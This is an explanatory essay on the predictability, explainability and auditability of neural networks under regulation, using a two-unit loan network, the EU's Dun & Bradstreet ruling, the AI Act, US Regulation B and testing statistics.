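# Can neural networks be both predictable and explainable enough to regulate?

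## What predictable, explainable and auditable mean

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules someone wrote down. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such programs to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Regulators, including the European Union's, increasingly want those decisions to be predictable, explainable and auditable. These are different properties, and a system can have one without another, although people lump them together as transparency in everyday talk.

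In their handbook chapter *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) imagine a bank that uses a machine learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the program never receives the applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. Someone then submits ten genuine applications that a separate panel of human judges considers equally good, and the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

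How much an auditor can find out next depends on the type of program. A decision tree is a branching series of simple tests on the inputs, and an auditor who reads one may discover that it uses addresses to mark down applicants who come from, or once lived in, mostly poor areas. Race is not an input, but the address stands in for it. With a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write, it may "prove nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" the program judges applicants by race. Neither outcome is certain, because some trees are too big to read and researchers have built tools for looking inside networks since 2014. The ten test applications expose the pattern without anyone opening the program. Someone who has seen the results could predict the next refusal with some confidence without knowing its cause.

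Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that software that takes over a social task inherits the demands people already make of whoever did the task before. They list responsibility (people can find out who answers for a failure), transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability and a tendency not to "make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". They call this list a small sample, and note that these criteria might not appear in a machine learning journal concerned with how an algorithm scales up to more computers.

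They explain predictability by comparing it with the courts. Under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, judges follow past decisions wherever they can, because people need to write contracts knowing how a court will treat them. An engineer may find it baffling to tie the future to the past when methods keep improving, but a legal system's job is less to optimise society than to give citizens a stable environment in which to plan their lives. So the people a system governs are the ones who most need to be able to predict it. For example, a bank's statisticians may be able to forecast next year's approval rate, but that doesn't help a family saving for a deposit.

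### Learned models and a network of two units

The mortgage program is a learned model, so its behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data, not from written rules. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes AI that works by "explicitly defined rules" from AI that relies on an implicit encoding of information, which can come from experience or raw data. ISO and IEC note that outputs from an implicit encoding have a given probability of error.

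A neural network stores information in the connections between many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on a result. In one very common design, the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A network that can judge mortgages differs from an untrained one of the same shape only in its weights and constants.

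Training sets the weights. The bank collects past applications and their outcomes. A training program starts the network with random weights. It then runs a past application through the network, compares the output with the recorded outcome, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have brought the output closer. It adjusts each weight a little in that direction, and goes through the whole collection this way many times. No one decides that a particular address should count against an applicant. If addresses in the records correlate with unpaid loans, or with the prejudices of earlier loan officers, training will build that pattern into the weights, and nothing in the weights will identify it.

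A network small enough to work by hand makes this concrete. Suppose the bank records only an applicant's income *i* and debt *d*, and rescales both so that they run from 0 to 1. The network has two units and computes

score = max(0, *i* − *d*) − max(0, *d* − 0.5)

where max(0, *x*) means *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The bank approves anyone whose score reaches 0.2. The income unit, max(0, *i* − *d*), gives the amount by which income exceeds debt, and gives zero when debt is equal or larger. The debt unit, max(0, *d* − 0.5), stays at zero until debt passes the halfway mark and then grows with it.

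For an applicant with *i* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.6, income minus debt is −0.1, so the income unit gives 0. Debt is 0.1 above the halfway mark, so the debt unit gives 0.1. The score is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is below 0.2, so the bank refuses the loan.

Names such as "income unit" are added by people interpreting the network. Training would produce only the numbers: weights of 1 on income and −1 on debt in one unit, a weight of 1 on debt and a constant of −0.5 in the other, and weights of 1 and −1 on the two units' outputs in the score. Anyone can name two units in a minute, but this is much harder for the networks behind today's chatbots, which have many billions of weights.

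### Explanations, and for whom

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines explainability as the property of a system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Under this definition, calling a system explainable requires naming who is meant to understand it, since a formula that satisfies the engineer who built the loan network may mean nothing to the applicant. ISO/IEC treat users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people subject to a decision as separate stakeholders with their own objectives.

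ISO/IEC also concede that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". For example, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST and part of a framework now under revision, links transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how the system reached a decision, and interpretability to why it did so and what the decision means to the user. ISO/IEC instead use explainability as the umbrella term. The difference could matter, because an official who demands explainability in NIST's sense will get an account of the mechanism, while an applicant who was refused most likely wants to know why.

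A demand for the mechanism is easy to meet if taken literally. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that an engineer can print every weight and intermediate value in a neural network. The printout describes the decision accurately, but it is useless for all but the most trivial problems. The two-unit network is trivial enough that its one-line printout serves as an explanation. Decision trees aren't always readable either. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a boundary at which two quantities are equal, and the loan network's comparison of income with debt involves such a boundary. A tree that tests one input at a time cannot make the comparison directly, so it breaks the boundary into a staircase of small rules that informs a human no better than a network's weights would.

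Sheh and Monteath also sort explanations by the source of their information. An introspective explanation draws on the process that produced the decision. A post-hoc rationalisation can come from watching the process from outside and fitting an account to it, but many accounts can fit the same decision. The refused applicant's debts are larger than their income and also above the halfway mark. A clerk who knew nothing about the network could cite either fact, or the applicant's postcode, without contradicting the refusal. Sheh and Monteath think a rationalisation is enough for a service robot whose user wonders why it took a longer route, but that forensic and compliance work needs introspective explanations. However, the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is.

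### Claims that an outsider can check

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against standards set in advance. The evaluation also covers how people build, test and run the system. Auditability depends on things like documentation, traceable data and access to logs, and does not require the system to be transparent or explainable. An opaque network with complete records may therefore be easier to audit than a readable rule with none, though the paper also counts opacity among the chief technical obstacles to auditing.

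An audit checks claims, and the check is useful only if the claim is definite enough to turn out false and a second competent outsider can repeat the work and reach the same result. Otherwise the finding is only one auditor's opinion. Many published claims don't meet this standard. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from the public documents of 12 AI model developers and found that an outsider could directly verify only 21 per cent of them using the information that came with each claim. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal aimed at the leading AI companies, therefore includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit.

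A claim can also be auditable without answering the question that matters. The mortgage bank's claim that its program never receives an applicant's race is auditable, because any two inspectors would read the list of inputs and agree that it is true. The lawsuit is about a different claim, that the program treats equally qualified applicants alike, and the inspectors need the ten applications to check it.

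### Three grades of predictability

An explanation usually comes after the event. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and argues that the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, rather than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. Predictability comes in degrees, however, so a regulator who requires predictable AI is requiring very little unless they specify the degree.

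Case-level predictability means that a person can foresee the output for a particular case, for instance that an applicant with a known income and debt will be refused. Statistical predictability means that someone knows the error rate over a stated population within a margin, for instance that 3% to 5% of the borrowers the bank approves this year will default. Worst-case predictability means that a bound on the output holds for every input in a stated set. An example would be a guarantee that the network never approves anyone whose debt exceeds their income. This guarantee would cover future applicants, but an applicant with more income than debt couldn't use it to foresee their own result.

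*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference between the case-level and statistical grades with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have the same average performance, 62.5 per cent, over journeys that vary in how winding and how foggy the road is, so a report of averages would not distinguish them. One system's failures depend mostly on the bends and another's mostly on the fog, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can decide whether to get in. Two of the six have failures that follow no simple pattern.

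According to the same paper, full verification is no longer feasible for many AI systems, especially general-purpose ones, and average accuracy is no longer enough. The paper instead aims to estimate whether a system will succeed in each individual case, which is less than knowing exactly what it will produce. Someone who orders a marketing speech wants to be sure that it will be persuasive and inoffensive, but would be disappointed if they could predict every sentence. A loan applicant wants to predict the decision, while the bank wants to predict whether the decision will turn out to be right.

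Engineers who test AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks such as modifying code or managing a database, use "predictable" more narrowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call an agent predictable when its stated confidence reliably indicates how it will perform, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the word in the same sense. This partly requires calibration, which means that an agent should complete 80 per cent of the tasks on which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Calibration alone provides only statistical predictability. A car that completed 62.5 per cent of its journeys and reported 62.5 per cent confidence before every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would not help a passenger tell which journeys would fail. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether an agent's confidence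 is higher on tasks it completes than on tasks it fails.

Predicting the answer in a particular case also requires the system to give the same answer each time it is given that case. The loan network always does, but agents built on language models often do not. Rabanser and colleagues score this separately as consistency. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts at a task scores 0 for that task, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. Worst-case bounds address this problem, and Rabanser and colleagues address it by keeping the severity of failures out of their overall score.

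### Foreseeable outcomes and unforeseeable moves

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, was predictable in its results but not in its moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that its programmers could not enter a good move for every position because there are far too many positions. A machine confined to moves that its programmers thought good would also have played no better than they did, and they were not world champions. The programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee how Deep Blue would answer a particular attack on its king, but kept a justified confidence that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win.

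Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* describes a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but can confidently predict the destination, because they know where the friend is trying to go and trust the friend to get there. One reader replied that this is not strange, because anyone can forecast the temperature of a room with its thermostat set to 20°C even though nobody can forecast when the heating will come on, since the thermostat switches it in response to the room's temperature at that moment.

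Confidence in a system's overall results requires a clear criterion of success and some reason to think that the system meets it. Lending can supply both, so a bank may rightly expect a network to produce a healthy set of loans even if its individual decisions surprise everyone. But that confidence doesn't help an applicant predict the decision on their own loan. In their chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask that programs with social functions be predictable to the people they govern, but they also warn that the specific behaviour of a very general AI may not be predictable "apart from its safety", even if its programmers do everything right.

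A complete explanation does not make a decision predictable either. One classic account in the philosophy of science treats an explanation as a deduction of the event from general laws and starting conditions, so whoever can explain an event could also have predicted it. This holds only if the starting conditions are known in time. Suppose the bank replaces its network with one written rule, to approve an applicant when income minus debt exceeds a margin, and sets the margin each morning based on its own borrowing costs. Every applicant can read the rule. After a refusal, a clerk can explain the decision completely by quoting that day's margin, and two auditors with the bank's records would agree that the clerk is right. But neither the clerk nor the applicant could have predicted the decision the evening before.

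## What the law requires

When a bank's neural network rejects a loan application, an applicant in the European Union can demand an explanation of how the decision was made, while a lender in the United States must state its main reasons. Other duties are owed to officials or to the staff who use a system, and cover test results, records and internal controls that the applicant never sees. None of these laws requires a bank to use a model that a person can read from end to end, and they do little to help anyone predict a particular decision.

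### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the courts call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why eventually led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain.

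CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. When a company makes a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more, and lost in 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

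The City of Vienna had to enforce the ruling but declined, because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing new since losing. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to decide exactly what the company should hand over. The court also saw clear signs that the company's account did not fit the facts. The information CK had received, including the score, showed that she had very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company therefore seemed to have explained a different result from the one she had challenged.

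The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list of what CK should receive:

- the personal data about her that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which the company gave different data the same value.

CK could use these to redo the calculation. The refused applicant in the two-unit loan network could do the same. They would use the bank's rule for rescaling euros to numbers between 0 and 1, which turns their income into 0.5 and their debt into 0.6. Putting those numbers into the one-line formula would give them −0.1, the same result the bank got. The intervals matter for the same reason as the rescaling rule, since someone who knows their date of birth but not which ages each band covers can't use a formula that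 takes "age band 3".

However, redoing the calculation would not prove that the company had used that formula. The expert therefore added one more item, a list of scores produced under the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's. If the formula failed to reproduce those scores, something was wrong. A company that invented a formula would also have to invent a year of scores to match it. But this check may require other people's personal data.

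### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK may require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. It did not adopt the expert's list. The word "actually" makes the requirement very close to what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what a model in fact computed. If the operator's refusal came from one profile and Dun & Bradstreet explained another, the company must explain how it arrived at the profile behind the refusal. CK can also ask about any difference between that profile and the favourable result the company gave her.

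A faithful explanation can still fall short of what the law requires. The Court ruled that a company does not meet its duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The printout of weights that Sheh and Monteath considered accurate but useless would therefore not satisfy EU law. However complicated the operations are, the company still has to explain them in a form the person can understand.

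According to the judgment, the national court could find it sufficient, for example, to tell a person profiled in this way how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which is easy to give for the loan network. The refused applicant had an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.6, and needed a score of 0.2. If the debt had been 0.3, the income unit would have given 0.2 and the debt unit 0, so the bank would have approved the loan. If the debt had stayed the same, the applicant would have needed an income of 0.9, which gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The bank can explain both changes without mentioning a weight.

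These counterfactuals are true and useful, and anyone with access to the network can check them by running it, but they describe its outputs more than its procedure. They also let the bank choose which changes to mention. In the mortgage case, a bank could truthfully tell a black applicant that a smaller debt would have secured the loan, without adding that a different address would have too. That omission is harder to defend because the Court required that the person be able to understand which of their data the company used. But the Court left the national court to decide whether a counterfactual is enough in a given case.

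The Court based the right to an explanation on its purpose, which is to help people use Article 22 of the GDPR. That article lets someone contest an automated decision and put their own point of view, and they can hardly do either without knowing the reasons. This purpose concerns decisions already made. Suppose the refused applicant pays their debt down to 0.3 and applies again six months later, after the bank has retrained its network on newer loans. The bank may refuse again, and its earlier explanation would still have been correct. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted predictability so that people could plan, but the judgment does not oblige a company to keep its model the same for that purpose.

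### Who gets to check

The Vienna court had worried that the right would be worthless if a company could give false information and the person had no way to find out. The Court of Justice of the European Union only partly addressed this concern. CK can obtain her personal data, including the credit profile the company generated, and check that the data are correct. She can also insist on an account of what the company actually did. But the judgment does not guarantee her the means to check that account herself. If the evidence includes trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court instead.

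That authority or court then weighs CK's interests against those of the company and the other people, and decides case by case how much she may see. Austria had a law that normally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret, but the Court held that under EU law a member state can't fix the result of the weighing in advance. So a company can no longer refuse access just by citing a trade secret, though it may persuade a judge to keep the formula from the applicant. If it does, only officials can audit the account. How well this protects applicants will depend on whether the officials have the time and expertise to do what the Vienna court's expert proposed.

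### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine takes alone. If a loan officer makes a real decision after looking at the network's score, Article 15(1)(h) may not help the applicant. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems largely as products, reaches further. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists as including those used for credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Tools for detecting financial fraud are exempt. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its name on it. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring network is both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

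In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the main duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. So as of December 2026, no bank has to comply with Articles 13, 14 and 15 yet.

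Article 13, on transparency, is mainly for the deployer, the organisation using the system. The provider must design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply correct, complete and clear instructions. The instructions must state the accuracy the deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might change it. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. They must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". A provider whose network has no built-in way of explaining its outputs could read those words as permission to leave this information out, although the general duty to make the output interpretable would still apply.

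Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system while it is running. The provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, to notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and to override or stop it. They should also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 comes closer than anything else in the Act to requiring case-level predictability. A loan officer who knows only that a network is right 95 per cent of the time has no more reason to override one decision than another. To override decisions well, the officer needs some idea of which ones are likely to be wrong. Article 14 doesn't specify how much the officer must know about this.

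The Act is more definite about statistical predictability. Article 15 requires a system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life, and the provider must declare its accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 9, providers must also test a system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Otherwise, a provider could choose a threshold after seeing the results and pass any system. But the Act sets no figure for credit scoring or any other use, and requires only that the thresholds suit the system's purpose.

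The law has no general requirement for worst-case predictability. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which requires serious effort but not a proven bound of the kind engineers seek in aviation certification. A bank could satisfy Article 15 with a good error rate alone.

### The file for the authorities

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities. Annex IV, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, sets the minimum contents. The documentation must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise, where the training data came from, and how the provider selected and labelled the data. It must also record any trade-off the provider made between the Act's technical requirements, include test logs and reports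 dated and signed by the people responsible, and state the system's accuracy for specific groups of people it will be used on. A provider that plans to change the system later can describe the changes in advance, much as medical device makers do in their change plans.

One of the items is "the relevance of the different parameters". A provider could go through the loan network's few weights one at a time, but for a large network the phrase must mean something coarser, perhaps the main inputs, though the Annex doesn't define it. Most of the other items concern how people built and tested the system, which a provider can document without being able to explain a single decision. The file therefore serves auditability, in Verma and colleagues' sense, more than explanation.

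The provider must keep the documentation for ten years. It must also keep the system's automatic logs, generally for at least six months, so that someone can later trace what happened. The 2026 amendment lets small mid-cap companies, as well as small and medium-sized ones, give the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

For credit scoring, the provider checks that the file meets the Act's requirements. Market surveillance authorities can examine it afterwards, and for banks the authority is normally the financial supervisor. These authorities have a right to the full documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as they need them for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the other tests or found them insufficient. This access may not be enough to confirm the claims in the file. The source code of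 a learned model may also reveal little, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights.

National bodies that enforce equality law have a different route. Since the amendment, they obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't show whether someone has broken equality law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise tests of the system. The tests could resemble the ten mortgage applications, with an official body submitting them and the bank required to cooperate.

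### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only provision here that directly concerns the applicant. A person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right also applies when a human made the decision, which closes a gap in the GDPR. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

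Article 86 of the EU AI Act may require less than the GDPR does. A bank could say that its network gave the applicant a low score, that a loan officer followed the score, and that income and debt were the main elements. This arguably covers the system's role and the decision's main elements, but it doesn't tell the applicant how the network turned income and debt into a low score. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 86, and it could read "meaningful" as strictly there as it did in the GDPR.

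It is also unclear when the right begins, and nothing in Article 86 settles the question. The amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 to 15, but Article 86 is in a later chapter. Going by the dates Osborne Clarke set out, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed. A bank could argue that there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed other articles by name but not this one.

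### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, notes that under the regulation lenders can't just cite internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

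The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, explains the duty further in its official interpretation. *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. This is a faithfulness requirement like the one in the Austrian case, and a lender that refused someone because of their car's age but cited their income would break it.

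But a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". For the refused applicant in the loan network, a notice listing "debt" and "income" would probably satisfy the law. The applicant would learn which facts mattered but not that a debt of 0.3 would have been low enough. If they guessed that the halfway mark of 0.5 was low enough and reapplied with that debt, they would score 0 and the bank would refuse them again.

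The CFPB also describe how a lender that uses a scoring system can select its reasons. It can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average score of applicants who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Or it can make the same comparison with the average of all applicants. Both methods are acceptable, and they can rank the reasons differently. Suppose a traditional scorecard awards points for three factors, with a pass mark of 80:

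| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 22 |
| Debt | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Income | 30 | 35 | 38 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points on length of residence when compared with applicants who barely passed, but 20 points on debt when compared with all applicants. The lender could list all three factors here, but if there were thirty it would have to choose, because the CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The two methods might then produce different lists for the same refusal.

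Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. This is true of a scorecard but usually not of a neural network. In the loan network, debt affects both units, and its effect in the income unit depends on the applicant's income, so debt has no score of its own. A lender needs another method to divide the credit or blame between the inputs. The CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but "similar" is hard to define for a model with no factor scores to compare.

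In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB stated that a lender using complex models can't excuse itself by claiming that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (reported in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when those reasons don't accurately reflect why they refused the applicant.

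The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons, with no exemption for neural networks, because the circulars only interpreted rules that already existed. As NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, points out, the withdrawal changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation. But lenders no longer have a plain warning about neural networks in particular, and they may reasonably infer that the agency has other priorities.

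The CFPB made a more substantial change in April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes how it removed the "effects test" from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. The test, better known as disparate impact, allowed claims against a lending practice that fell harder on one group without a good enough justification, even if the lender intended no discrimination. The lawsuit over the race-blind mortgage program is this kind of case. The ten applications show how the program affects black applicants, but not that anyone at the bank intended that effect. Under the amended regulation, the applicants would need to make another argument, for example that the bank chose addresses in order to exclude them, or rely on another law, such as the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages.

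The change didn't touch the duty to give reasons. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, lists the provisions the rule amends, which cover disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A refused applicant can still learn that their address counted against them, but they have lost one way to use that information. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026.

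### Guidance on banks' models

Supervisors also want to know whether a bank's models work, mainly because a bad model can lose the bank a lot of money. From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued as Bulletin 2026-13. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that a bank test its models during development, check that the ideas behind them are sound, compare their predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring them in use. These practices address statistical predictability and serve the bank and its supervisor, but they don't directly help an applicant who is refused.

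According to the OCC, the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI, which produces text and images, and AI agents, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a conventional neural network that scores credit applications, but not a language model used for the same task. This leaves the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict with the least guidance. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including these systems. Regulation B still applies to a credit refusal, whichever kind of model the lender used.

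Canada has taken a broader approach. Its financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated banks and insurers and expressly counts AI and machine learning methods as models. Institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, and review and monitor the riskier ones more closely. For example, a model that decides who gets a mortgage would need closer scrutiny than one that forecasts a branch's envelope use. OSFI looks for an explanation that satisfies the institution's own reviewers. Like the American guidance, E-23 gives a refused applicant no right to see that explanation.

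### Duties on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. These laws mostly address severe risks and say little about individual decisions. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) outlines the first two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers,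 starting in 2028. Outsiders can hold a company to its published commitments, but Chaudhury found that they often can't verify such claims from the published material alone. An Illinois auditor should be able to verify more. None of the three laws gives a loan applicant an explanation, even if the bank's software runs on one of these models.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What would satisfy it | Position in December 2026 |
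|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Company responsible for a wholly automated decision, to the person affected | A short, clear account of the procedure actually applied; a counterfactual may be enough | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, to the deployer | Instructions stating accuracy and known limits, with output the deployer can interpret | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
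| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, to the deployer's oversight staff | Enough understanding to notice failures and override the system, which calls for some case-level predictability | Same dates |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Provider, to deployers and authorities | Statistical predictability: thresholds set before testing and a declared level of accuracy | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider, to the authorities | Records of the design, data, tests and planned changes | Same dates |
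| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026; effect before December 2027 disputable |
| Regulation B | Lender, to the refused applicant | The principal reasons, matching the factors actually scored, with no need to say how they counted | In force; Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 withdrawn |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | No enforceable duty; practices for banks | Statistical predictability through validation and monitoring | Issued April 2026; excludes generative AI and agents |
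| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Banks and insurers, to the Canadian regulator | Model inventory, risk ratings, review and monitoring | From 1 May 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the public and the state | Published safety framework and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the public and the state | Published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
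| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Annual independent audit | In effect from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

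## Predicting behaviour through tests and proofs

A bank can learn a good deal about how its neural network will behave without knowing why it behaves that way. It can run the network on many applications and count the mistakes to estimate its error rate. Or it can prove mathematically that the output stays within some limit for every applicant of a certain kind. Both methods work well for small networks with narrow tasks. They are much harder to apply to language models, partly because nobody can write down exactly what those models should do.

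### What a clean record shows

Suppose a bank tries its network on *n* applications and finds no mistakes. The true error rate may still be above zero, because the bank may have been lucky. If every application has the same chance *p* of producing a mistake, independently of the others, then the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank can ask how large *p* would have to be for a clean record to have only a 5 per cent chance:

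(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the bank tests 300 applications and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is at most about 1 per cent. The confidence level means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find no errors. A regulator who relies on many of these bounds should expect a few to be wrong.

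This is the "rule of three", which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends especially to surgeons. It credits the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* Under the rule, a new operation that a surgeon has performed 30 times without a death could still have a death rate of up to 10 per cent.

The rule requires impractically long tests when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. For large passenger aircraft, regulators want any catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Setting 3/*n* equal to one in a billion gives *n* = 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to fly that many hours.

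Engineers get around this by combining parts. If two independent components each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Each component needs 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a manufacturer can manage. But two neural networks that learned from the same data may not be independent, because they may have the same gap in their training and fail at the same time.

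### Driverless cars

Road deaths are rare per mile, but their rate is much higher than aviation's limit. In 2024 about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. The maker of a driverless car would need about 250 million miles without a death to show from the driving record alone that the car does at least as well.

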